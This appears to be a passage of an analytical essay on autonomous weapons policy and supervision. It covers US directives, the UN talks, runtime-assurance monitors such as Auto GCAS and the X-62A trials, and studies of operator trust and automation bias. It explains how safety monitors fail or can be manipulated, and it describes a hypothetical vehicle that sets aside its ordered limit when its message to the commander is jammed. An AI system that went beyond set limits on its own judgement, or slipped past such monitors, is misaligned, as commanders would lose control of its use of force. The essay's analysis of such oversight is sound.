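The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that, contrary to common belief, the directive does not ban these weapons or require a human "in the loop" to approve each attack.

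Its purpose is to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack, including excessive harm to civilians. By this definition, a surprising manoeuvre is acceptable if the force falls where the user intended. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes a letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego says the 2023 procedures are supposed to ensure that weapons work as expected and intended, stay within a geographical limit, allow someone to terminate them, and withstand an enemy's attempts to manipulate them.

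The Pentagon requires extensive testing for every weapon. Senior officials must also approve non-exempt autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a new review if changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval, but someone has to decide when a change is large enough. For learned agents, this is the most important clause, because retraining can change a weapon's behaviour without changing how it looks from outside.

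The rule on human judgement is looser. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tan notes that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right level depends on the setting. Little public evidence shows how strict the senior review is. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review for urgent military need.

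On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires it to review the text every year. Public reports do not make clear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which resembles half of Scharre's account of control. The memorandum does not list the other half, the user's ability to predict what the system will do, although reliability covers part of it.

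Congress may add firmer rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the review into law and require ways to intervene, records of how a weapon chose its targets, and a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, considers its passage uncertain and notes that the House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. Surprises are too rare for one operator to learn from, and the register would help with this. But the draft assigns the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

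Military practice may be moving the other way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine from April that envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, but failures could go uncorrected if no one is monitoring for them.

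### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 its expert group agreed by consensus on elements for a possible new instrument but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. Before the review conference in November, Human Rights Watch joined other campaigners in calling for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

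About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but they did not get them. The conference ended early on 21 November and gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and the convention needs the consent of all 128 parties.

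After the conference, the ICRC repeated its call for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. States have adopted no such ban, so for now only the general law of war applies. Any ban would also have to specify how predictable a weapon must be, and to whom. The Patriot, for example, would probably have passed a test that required only that its designers could explain its rules.

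### Humans surprise their commanders too

Supporters of autonomy can answer that armies already tolerate unpredictable agents. Soldiers misread orders, panic and fire on their own side, and some commit atrocities. Scharre accepts this but replies that the fair comparison is between an autonomous weapon and the same weapon with a person who approves each attack. Both can fail, but the person can halt the supervised weapon before it does more damage.

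The Tornado case is a hard test for this reply, because people decided to fire. The Patriot software mislabelled the aircraft, and the crew acted on the label with only a minute to decide and no link to the wider air picture. A human approver is a safeguard only if they have time to think and some information that does not come from the machine. UNIDIR doubts that teaming humans with machines is enough, and cites aerospace research in which more autonomy sometimes increased users' workload and left them struggling to understand what the system was doing.

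Human errors are also less independent than in the example of the 50 crews. Patriot crews had all learned to trust the system, just as American fighter pilots had all learned not to shoot from the front. Even so, a soldier who sees that the target is friendly can stop, regardless of training, and a commander can question the soldier afterwards.

No army requires that its soldiers never surprise their commanders, so the comparison with humans defeats any demand that weapons never surprise their users. The comparison is a much weaker argument against requiring a commander to know roughly whom an attack will hit, because commanders expect to know this when soldiers attack too, and courts can punish soldiers who ignore that expectation.

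### Whether a predictable weapon is easier to defeat

Supporters of autonomy also object that an enemy can learn the habits of a predictable weapon. The objection is sound if the weapon always does the same thing. Suppose a drone can reach its target by a northern or a southern route, and the enemy can watch only one. If the drone always flies north, the enemy will catch it every time. If it chooses at random with equal odds, the enemy will catch it half the time. But its commander still knows it will take one of the two routes and can check both for civilians beforehand, so the commander can foresee the effects without knowing which route it will take.

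An enemy may still be able to predict a weapon that its owner cannot. Many learned agents always give the same output for the same inputs, so an enemy who captures a copy can rehearse against it thousands of times and find weaknesses that the owner's tests missed. Scharre lists enemy manipulation as a possible cause of mass fratricide. Gallego (2026) adds that an adversary might trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon to get an allied country to withdraw American access to its bases.

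Some predictable limits help the enemy. If a weapon holds its fire near civilians, enemy troops have a reason to hide among them. Soldiers who obey the law give them the same reason, and armies accept that disadvantage. Limiting a weapon to tested conditions is a bigger problem for the case for predictability. If a weapon must stop whenever it meets something outside its tests, an enemy can disable it by creating such a situation.

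## The view that machines may improvise inside fixed limits

The middle view between accepting surprises and forbidding them is that a machine may find its own way to a goal if people decide beforehand what it must never do. The operator of the patrol aircraft would not need to know why it turned early, as long as a reliable safeguard kept it out of the closed square. Supporters disagree about what the safeguard should be. Wood relies mainly on a person who knows the machine well, while engineers put more trust in a second, simpler program that can take over.

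### Handlers of opaque systems

Search likened supervising an agent to handling a dog, and Wood uses the comparison to propose how armies should train and organise. A soldier who sends a combat assault dog into a building cannot inspect its reasons and knows that it may disobey. Armies use such dogs anyway, because each has a handler who has worked with it long enough to sense when it might misbehave. Wood wants the people in charge of opaque systems to see themselves as handlers too, rather than as "users", a word he thinks suits people working with tools like hammers.

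Handlers need familiarity with the system more than an account of its inner workings. Wood would have them join while the system is still in training, so that they see the data and the mistakes, and would encourage them to trick or break it. After a mission, they would help technicians look for faults and have a say in any retraining. They have to start early because systems trained differently can respond differently to the same order. For example, a hunting retriever told to fetch runs straight for the object, while a guide dog first makes sure that its owner is safe.

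The handler is also responsible for what the system does. An officer may order its use, but the handler must judge on the spot whether using it would be lawful, and halt the strike if it would endanger too many civilians. This gives a court a named person to hold responsible, which was missing in Scherer's case of the mistaken sniper nest. But if the cause is a rare, previously unseen fault, the handler would be punished for bad luck.

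The claim that familiarity with a machine helps people predict its behavior has little support. Wood points to pilots and tank commanders who sense that something is wrong before they can say what. But he concedes in a note that pet owners, who also have this sense, are not always good at predicting what their animals will do, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. A software update can also change an agent between two flights, whereas a dog stays much the same from one day to the next.

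Wood acknowledges that the analogy with dogs has limits. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, usually in one particular situation, while software fails because of programming errors, electronic warfare or poisoned training data. Handlers therefore have to learn different warning signs, and one mistake may point to a wider defect that a network can spread to many machines. Soldiers can also grow too fond of their equipment. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests pairing handlers with the program instead of the vehicle that carries it, so that they can accept losing the vehicle.

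Soldiers' bond with a machine can also mislead them. *Meaningful Human Command* gives the hypothetical example of a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function. The soldiers might mistake this for affection, and anyone who expected the vehicle to act out of loyalty would predict its next move wrongly.

Wood limits his proposal in ways that critics of autonomous weapons would recognise. He assumes that the system already complies with the law of war, and he considers it impermissible ever to use one that is egregiously unpredictable.

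### A subordinate with limited authority

*Meaningful Human Command* takes its model from mission command, a way of commanding people that goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. Commanders state what they want to achieve, why, and how much risk they accept, and subordinates work out how to do it. Doctrine calls this freedom "disciplined initiative".

The researchers want the same relationship with machines to replace "meaningful human control", in which a supervisor watches the system and can intervene in time. This supervision depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it reduces the speed that armies want from autonomy.

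An invented battle illustrates the model. A soldier needs immediate surgery, but enemy air defences keep rescue aircraft away, so the commander entrusts the casualty to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses one with partial cover and tells the vehicle to prioritise concealment over speed. The vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 percent to the journey time.

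On the way, the dry track throws up dust, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 percent, so the vehicle only reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and a detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message did not get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour later, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

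The story is weak evidence that machines can be such subordinates. In 2020 Robert Bunker asked whether shared understanding, intent, mission orders and initiative could apply to armed robots, and answered "yes and no". The researchers change all four answers to "yes", two of them with qualifications, based on a vehicle they made up. They also admit that nobody has yet defined what it would mean for a machine to understand a mission, or measured such understanding.

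In *The Devil You Know*, US Navy officers Clark and McLemore (2019) propose a limit that a commander can tighten or loosen by order. They call an AI system "restrained" if its operators slow it down so that people can understand its actions, and "unrestrained" if it is allowed to act too fast for that. The commander of a carrier group could unrestrain the ships' close-range defences in a crisis, accepting a higher risk of friendly fire, and restrain them again when tension eases.

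Clark and McLemore cite the Patriot missile system as a precedent. After Lieutenant White's death, the batteries switched to manual engagement, and the shootdowns of friendly aircraft stopped. They doubt that the Army could have relied on manual engagement against a stronger enemy.

The two terms describe only a system's pace. A slow system can still choose the wrong target, and a fast one may be harmless if it can do very little. Clark and McLemore would trust even an unrestrained system only with tasks it has been trained for, but their terms provide no way to restrict it to those tasks.

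### How runtime assurance works

Engineers have a method for this, called runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor takes over from a complex controller when a safety limit is about to be crossed. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the general design. On the patrol aircraft it would repeat the following steps many times a second:

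1. The complex controller, here the learned agent, proposes a command, such as a steeper turn. Nobody has proved that its commands are safe.
2. The monitor takes the aircraft's position, speed and heading and calculates the path it would follow if the recovery controller took over a moment later.
3. It compares this path with the safety limit, in this case the edge of the closed airspace.
4. If the path stays clear, the switch passes the agent's command on unchanged. If not, it gives control to the recovery controller.
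5. The recovery controller flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance, and the agent gets control back once the danger is over.

The monitor has to look ahead because an aircraft can be outside the closed airspace and still be unable to avoid it. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time.

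Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a level turn as the recovery manoeuvre for a fighter. With V for speed, g for gravity and φ for the angle of bank, the radius of the turn is

R = V² / (g tan φ).

At 800 kilometres an hour and 60 degrees of bank, the turn radius R is about 2.9 kilometres. If the patrol aircraft is flying straight at the boundary, the recovery controller must take over at least 2.9 kilometres away, plus about 220 metres for each second the aircraft takes to roll into the turn.

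Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery controller, but not the neural network. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers need not repeat this work when the network changes, which matters for agents that are often retrained. Airliners already use a version of the idea. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside one based on the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) reports that runtime checks prevented collisions among simulated F-16s even though their neural-network controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

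A good monitor would also raise the operator's threshold for overriding the machine. In the earlier example, the possible loss was 20 times the gain, and the threshold was about 5 percent. If the monitor limits the possible loss to the size of the gain, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and the operator can let most unexpected actions continue.

But the monitor enforces only the limits built into it. It would not react if a badly specified reward led the aircraft to leave ground unwatched, because that crosses no boundary. If the monitor used the same corrupted map as the agent, it would enforce the wrong boundary. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend checking the data that reach the monitor, and warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

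### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best evidence that pilots will accept such a monitor comes from the F-16. In autumn 2014 the US Air Force began equipping the jets with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In this case, the unverified controller that the monitor oversees is the human pilot.

In May 2016, a student pilot flying over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 G. His aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

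Although the system exists to prevent collisions, its developers ranked that requirement third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not start a recovery if one of its supporting components has failed, and it stays inactive during landings. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, select a smaller safety margin for low flying, or switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the order of the requirements was critical to the system's acceptance, and that the off switch helped pilots to trust it.

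Timing mattered just as much. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. The developers concluded that the system should act no earlier than 1.5 seconds before the point at which the recovery would scrape the ground. The student was descending fast enough to lose about 1,400 feet in that time. An alert pilot will have pulled up by then, so the system seldom overrules someone who is in control.

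One pilot told the researchers that a single false fly-up, a recovery with no collision to avoid, would probably make pilots turn the system off, leaving them without protection in a real emergency. The recovery was easy to accept because it resembled what pilots learn in training, and test pilots trusted the system more because they knew it was 98 percent reliable.

F-16 pilots' acceptance of the device is good evidence about monitors but weaker evidence about agents. The device makes one familiar manoeuvre for one obvious reason, so its behaviour is almost entirely scripted. When a monitor supervises a learned agent instead of a pilot, a machine behaves unpredictably for most of the flight. False activations don't frustrate an agent as they would a pilot, but each one still interrupts the mission.

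### Learned agents in a real fighter

In September 2023, machine-learning agents flew the X-62A in dogfights against a crewed F-16 over Edwards Air Force Base in California. The flights were part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which also measured pilots' trust in the agents. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the agent independently of its software. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour during these attacks.

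The team also wrote safety algorithms for the agent. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* cites a claim in a DARPA video that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. Kohler, writing for the Air Force, states that the safety pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

The limits on live flights seem to have ruled out the near-collisions that won the AlphaDogfight Trials for Heron's agent. The public does not know how much this weakened the agents, because officials withheld the win and loss counts for national security reasons.

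The safety record is also short. Even if all 21 of the programme's test flights had been dogfights with identical software, 21 flights without a disengagement would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a need for one on up to 13 percent of flights. In fact, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over those flights, nearly 5,000 per flight on average, and sometimes revised the control software within a day. That pace fits the argument for runtime assurance, because engineers can experiment with the software while the safeguards stay fixed. It fits Wood's proposal much less well, because a handler would hardly have got to know one version before the next arrived.

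*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists further gaps: the X-62A did not use real-world sensors and did not face contested conditions or an uncooperative adversary. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, told reporters that there was no path to certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

A year after the dogfights, the same jet tested the limits themselves. Singletary and colleagues had a human pilot try deliberately to break a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map and a limit of 4 G. Their software does not switch abruptly. It blends the two commands:

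command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × recovery command.

The weight λ is close to 0 far from a limit and rises to 1 at the limit, so a pilot can fly along the edge of the permitted area and keep some control.

The team reports success on all 14 test points, but the measured load exceeded 4 G by fractions of a G, the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, and the software intervened rather early above the floor. Its mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point in still air. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits covered, and the team now suggests adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air. Singletary heads a company that develops such software, but the team reports these faults openly.

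Learned agents have flown real aircraft under the supervision of safety pilots, and a filter with a mathematical guarantee has constrained a human pilot in real flight. The middle position requires combining a learned agent with such a filter. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applies a filter of this kind to a neural-network pilot. The filter prevented violations after the researchers tuned it, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

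### Limits that no instrument can measure

A monitor can enforce an altitude floor because an instrument measures height and a pull-up restores it. Separation is nearly as simple. Hobbs and colleagues write the rule that a wingman must stay 30 metres from the lead aircraft as

√((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0,

where x and y are the positions of the leader (L) and the wingman (W) at the same height. "Do not strike a protected object" is just as short in words, but no instrument measures protection.

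Part of the rule against attacking protected people and places can be written as coordinates. Planners can list the known hospitals, draw a margin around each and have the monitor block any attack inside it. This protects fixed sites on the list, but not an ambulance or a family in a lorry. Legal protection also changes with events. A house can lose it when snipers fire from its windows, and a soldier gains it when too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality is even harder to encode, because it requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, which no sensor measures.

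To protect things that move, the monitor would need software that recognises them, most likely another neural network. It would then be neither simple nor verified. *Certified Control* states that engineers can rely on a monitor only if its check is enough to ensure safety.

An imperfect monitor can still be useful if it makes different mistakes from the weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon selects 1,000 targets, 20 of which are protected, and that the monitor recognises 95 percent of protected objects. If its errors are independent of the weapon's, it lets 1 of the 20 through. If it shares the weapon's camera and training data, the same images may fool both, and it could let through all 20. If the monitor also wrongly blocks 5 percent of the 980 lawful targets, it refuses 49 of them, and a commander under attack would have the same reason to turn the monitor off as an F-16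 pilot after a false fly-up.

Runtime assurance is therefore better at enforcing where and when a weapon may attack than whom it may attack. But if people have checked that an area is free of civilians, a monitor that keeps the weapon inside it for a set time still does much of what Scharre's limits on place and duration require.

### When the limit is wrong

A limit that is usually right can be wrong in some situations. Auto GCAS needed exceptions because every landing brings an aircraft close to the ground, and its developers could write them because pilots approach the ground on purpose in only a few known situations. In combat, the situations that call for exceptions cannot be reduced to a short list. Suppose the patrol aircraft can avoid another jet only by cutting through the closed airspace. A monitor that treats the boundary as absolute would turn it back towards the collision. Singletary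 and colleagues combine several limits by tracking whichever is closest to being broken, which works as long as some manoeuvre satisfies all of them. When none does, somebody must already have decided which limit to break. Stopping is not always safe either, because a ship's defences that hold fire on a possibly friendly target may be holding fire on a missile.

Someone therefore needs the authority to relax a limit. The pilot has it with Auto GCAS, and the commander has it under Clark and McLemore's scheme. In the casualty evacuation, the vehicle itself has it, and exceeds its 5 percent allowance because it ranks saving the soldier higher. Most commanders would probably approve, but a verified monitor cannot enforce a limit that the machine may set aside whenever it predicts its commander would agree.

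The model can be fixed if orders distinguish between thresholds at which the vehicle should ask a person, such as the 5 percent delay, and limits that only a person may change. The vehicle could then take the detour on its own judgement but could never drive through a minefield to save time. This distinction matters most when there is an enemy, because the vehicle in the story gains freedom when its message fails to get through, and anyone with a jammer can block a message. Jamming does little harm if it only lengthens the journey, but if losing the link also loosened the limits on whom a weapon may attack, the enemy could decide when those limits applied.

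## How operators actually respond to autonomous systems

The arguments about surprises rest partly on guesses about operators. Search expects them to reject whatever they do not understand, which would mean throwing away good solutions. The inquiry into the lost Tornado described a Patriot crew trained to trust their system, and operators like them would let faults through. A British policy review, *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021), found too little research on trust within the armed forces to say which response is more common. Since then, researchers have surveyed several hundred officers and cadets and tested small groups of pilots in simulators and jets.

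### What officers say they would trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed senior officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include many future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war against an equal opponent, and rated their trust in it from 1 (strongly distrust) to 5 (strongly trust). The descriptions varied nine features at random so that Lushenko could estimate how much each one changed the rating. Nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings, he reported in *Trust but verify* (2024). The officers were a convenience sample (people he could reach) and do not represent the US military as a whole.

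Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, gives the full results on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Feature | Comparison | Change in average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | Highest level instead of lowest | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Human control | Fully autonomous instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| Regulation | International rules instead of none | +0.09 |
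| Purpose | Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Friendly troops saved | More instead of fewer | Rise |
| Platform | Ground, air or space | No clear change |
| Other countries using it | Adversaries, allies or partners | No clear change |

Lushenko concludes that officers can be sceptical of AI, but their average trust ratings were mildly favourable. Fully autonomous systems scored 0.59, or about 3.4 on the original five-point scale, where 3 is neutral. Systems that shared control with a person scored 0.68, or about 3.7. The officers trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always increase trust. They were warier of full autonomy in strikes, and one wrote of wanting precision above 95 percent if there was no human to hold accountable. Only the prospect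 of heavy civilian casualties had a very large effect, with the highest level bringing average trust down to 0.47, slightly below neutral.

The survey did not include departure from script among its nine features, so it can't show how officers would react to the patrol aircraft's early turn. The closest feature, human control, described how much a person supervised the system, not whether it did what that person expected. Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology in the belief that it will reliably perform as expected. Under this definition, even a good surprise counts against trust, because an aircraft that finds a better route than its operator had in mind has not performed as expected.

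The officers also judged the system from a description that included its precision, whereas an operator in combat has to infer precision from what the system does. Lushenko acknowledges that a questionnaire does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. His first article applies the survey to working with machines on the battlefield, and his second applies the same survey to advice to leaders on strategy. The officers read only that Army forces were adopting a new technology in a large war, which fits the battlefield setting better.

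In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains American university students to become officers. The cadets gave more than 4,000 ratings and trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept a system that would misidentify more targets, especially if it contributed a lot to the mission. They may be deliberately trading accuracy for success, which Lushenko distinguishes from naive optimism. But these cadets will be junior officers working close to the machines, and whatever their reason, their willingness to accept wrong targets is worrying when the machine is a weapon.

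Later surveys of service members have not filled the gap. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports on surveys of students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025, which mainly covered whether military uses of AI were ethically acceptable. An officer can find a system acceptable without being willing to rely on it. Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers weighed much the same factors as his American sample.

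### Measuring trust in the cockpit

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme tried to measure pilots' trust in an autonomous agent while they were using it. The agent was meant to fly the dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle. According to DARPA's *ACE*, a description of the programme, the pilot's work might include choosing targets and weapons. A pilot who keeps watching the agent has little attention left for this work, so where pilots direct their attention gives researchers a clue to how much they trust the agent.

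Test pilots made many of these flights in L-29s, two-seat jet trainers belonging to the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that sensors in the cockpit recorded the pilots' physiological responses. In January 2023 the Air Force Test Pilot School held a further trust experiment in simulators, and it planned more flights in the X-62A. Slides from NDIA, an American defence-industry association, set out how measurement of this kind can work in a dogfight:

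1. The agent flies the aircraft while the pilot does other tasks and can take over at any time.
2. Sensors record the pilot's heart rate, skin response and eye movements.
3. Researchers note when the pilot takes over and how much attention the other tasks receive.
4. A separate assessment uses the agent's record in similar situations to estimate how far it deserves trust.
5. Comparing this estimate with the pilot's behaviour shows whether the pilot is relying on the agent too much or too little.

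The fourth step is necessary because sensor data alone cannot show whether a pilot is using good judgement or neglecting the agent. A pilot who hardly looks at the agent may have good reason to trust it, or may be too busy to look. A long stare may mean that the pilot distrusts the agent, or that the agent is doing something difficult. The agent's past record is also least useful when the agent does something new, since there may be no similar situation to compare.

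The programme partly funded an experiment on helping pilots to divide their attention. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) had participants do combat-related tasks during live aerial manoeuvres, with and without a new "attention calibration system". They measured eye gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system on, performance and trust rose and mental workload fell.

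This is encouraging for cockpit design, but the higher trust is better calibrated only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little before. DARPA says it wants both to calibrate trust and to increase it, but those aims conflict when an agent performs badly and should lose trust. The researchers also only simulated the agents' control of the aircraft, so the experiment did not test how pilots respond when a learned agent surprises them.

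### When people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is evidence that it is wrong. It can lead people to act on a bad recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable.

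Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at the wings and tails of pictured aircraft to decide whether they were friendly or hostile. They practised five times with feedback and then judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which they could accept or ignore. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

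In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Their response to advice from the AI depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The chance that they would change their answer was 20 percent for those with the least background, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

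The pattern is plausible but modest, and it reflects how willing participants were to change an answer, not how often they were wrong. Someone who changed a wrong answer to a right one counted the same as someone who did the reverse. Participants also had some reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested, since they didn't know its advice was random.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the original sample who were also under 26 and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent, counting trials in which the advice was right.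 For trials with wrong advice alone, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for an untested one, whether the adviser was human or AI. Comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The cadets took part in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of the aircraft during practice, while the civilians identified 52 percent, little better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, but the groups may have differed in other ways that the researchers did not measure.

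The study's other main finding, that aversion was much more common than automation bias, is less secure. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, but they counted every unchanged answer as a rejection. Of the 516 cadet trials, about 258 should have included correct advice, and the researchers recorded 229 rejections, nearly nine in ten. The cadets got 77 percent right in practice, so they would usually have had the right answer before the advice arrived. Most of the recorded rejections therefore seem to come from cadets who agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

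Aversion to automation can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In the Patriot shootdowns, crews made the opposite mistake and accepted incorrect output. In both cases, the crews had little time to decide.

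A reliable machine may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues point to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has watched an agent make thousands of good turns has good reason to trust it but little practice at catching a bad turn, which makes that trust dangerous on the rare occasion when the agent fails.

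### Pilots directing uncrewed aircraft

Two simulator studies more closely resemble supervising Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 28 people in an F-16 simulator. Half were military pilots and half had little or no flying experience. Each directed four uncrewed aircraft on missions against enemy air defences. The system combined the aircraft's sensor data into a confidence score for each possible target, and participants were to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack. They could also check the score against the data from each aircraft. After each decision, they received a report on whether they had been right.

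Participants reported average trust of 3.8 out of 5 in missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.4 in missions with mostly bad ones. They followed bad recommendations less often than good ones. This is evidence that people can adjust their reliance, but participants were helped by reports after each decision, which combat operators often don't get.

Scielzo and Lin also report that early impressions lasted within a mission. When the system's accuracy changed partway through, trust did not change significantly. With unscripted behaviour, a bad surprise early in a mission could therefore spoil an operator's view of good ones later in it. Trust seemed to start afresh with each new mission. But the paper's mission schedule and its discussion of the results differ on which two missions had consistently poor or changing accuracy, so the finding needs repeating. The researchers work for CAE,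 a flight simulator maker, which paid for the study.

They had difficulty measuring trust through the body. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wrist sensors, and only the pilots' heart data were usable. Heart rates differed around the moments when pilots learned whether they had been right. The difference was statistically significant but less than a tenth of the normal variation. Gaze may be a better measure. Scielzo and Lin cite a 2024 study by Gibbs and colleagues that used eye movements in a preliminary model to classify operators' trust.

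In the other simulator study, Joseph Lyons and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory tested whether one faulty aircraft damages trust in the rest. They had 13 experienced fighter pilots monitor four uncrewed aircraft in each of six scenarios and choose one to strike a ground target. In four scenarios, one aircraft made errors. As Dolan reported in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (2024), the pilots did not significantly lower their trust in the others, but the faulty aircraft increased their mental workload. Lyons warned that the sample was small, and 13 pilots are too few to rule out a modest loss of trust.

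The researchers regard this selective trust as a sign of expertise, and they are right if the fault is confined to one aircraft, such as a broken sensor or a damaged wing. But if the error comes from a shared autonomy core, the other three aircraft probably have the same flaw, and a pilot who keeps trusting them is making a mistake. Pilots need to know what caused the error to decide which aircraft to distrust, but they usually cannot see the cause.

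### Why stated trust and reliance differ

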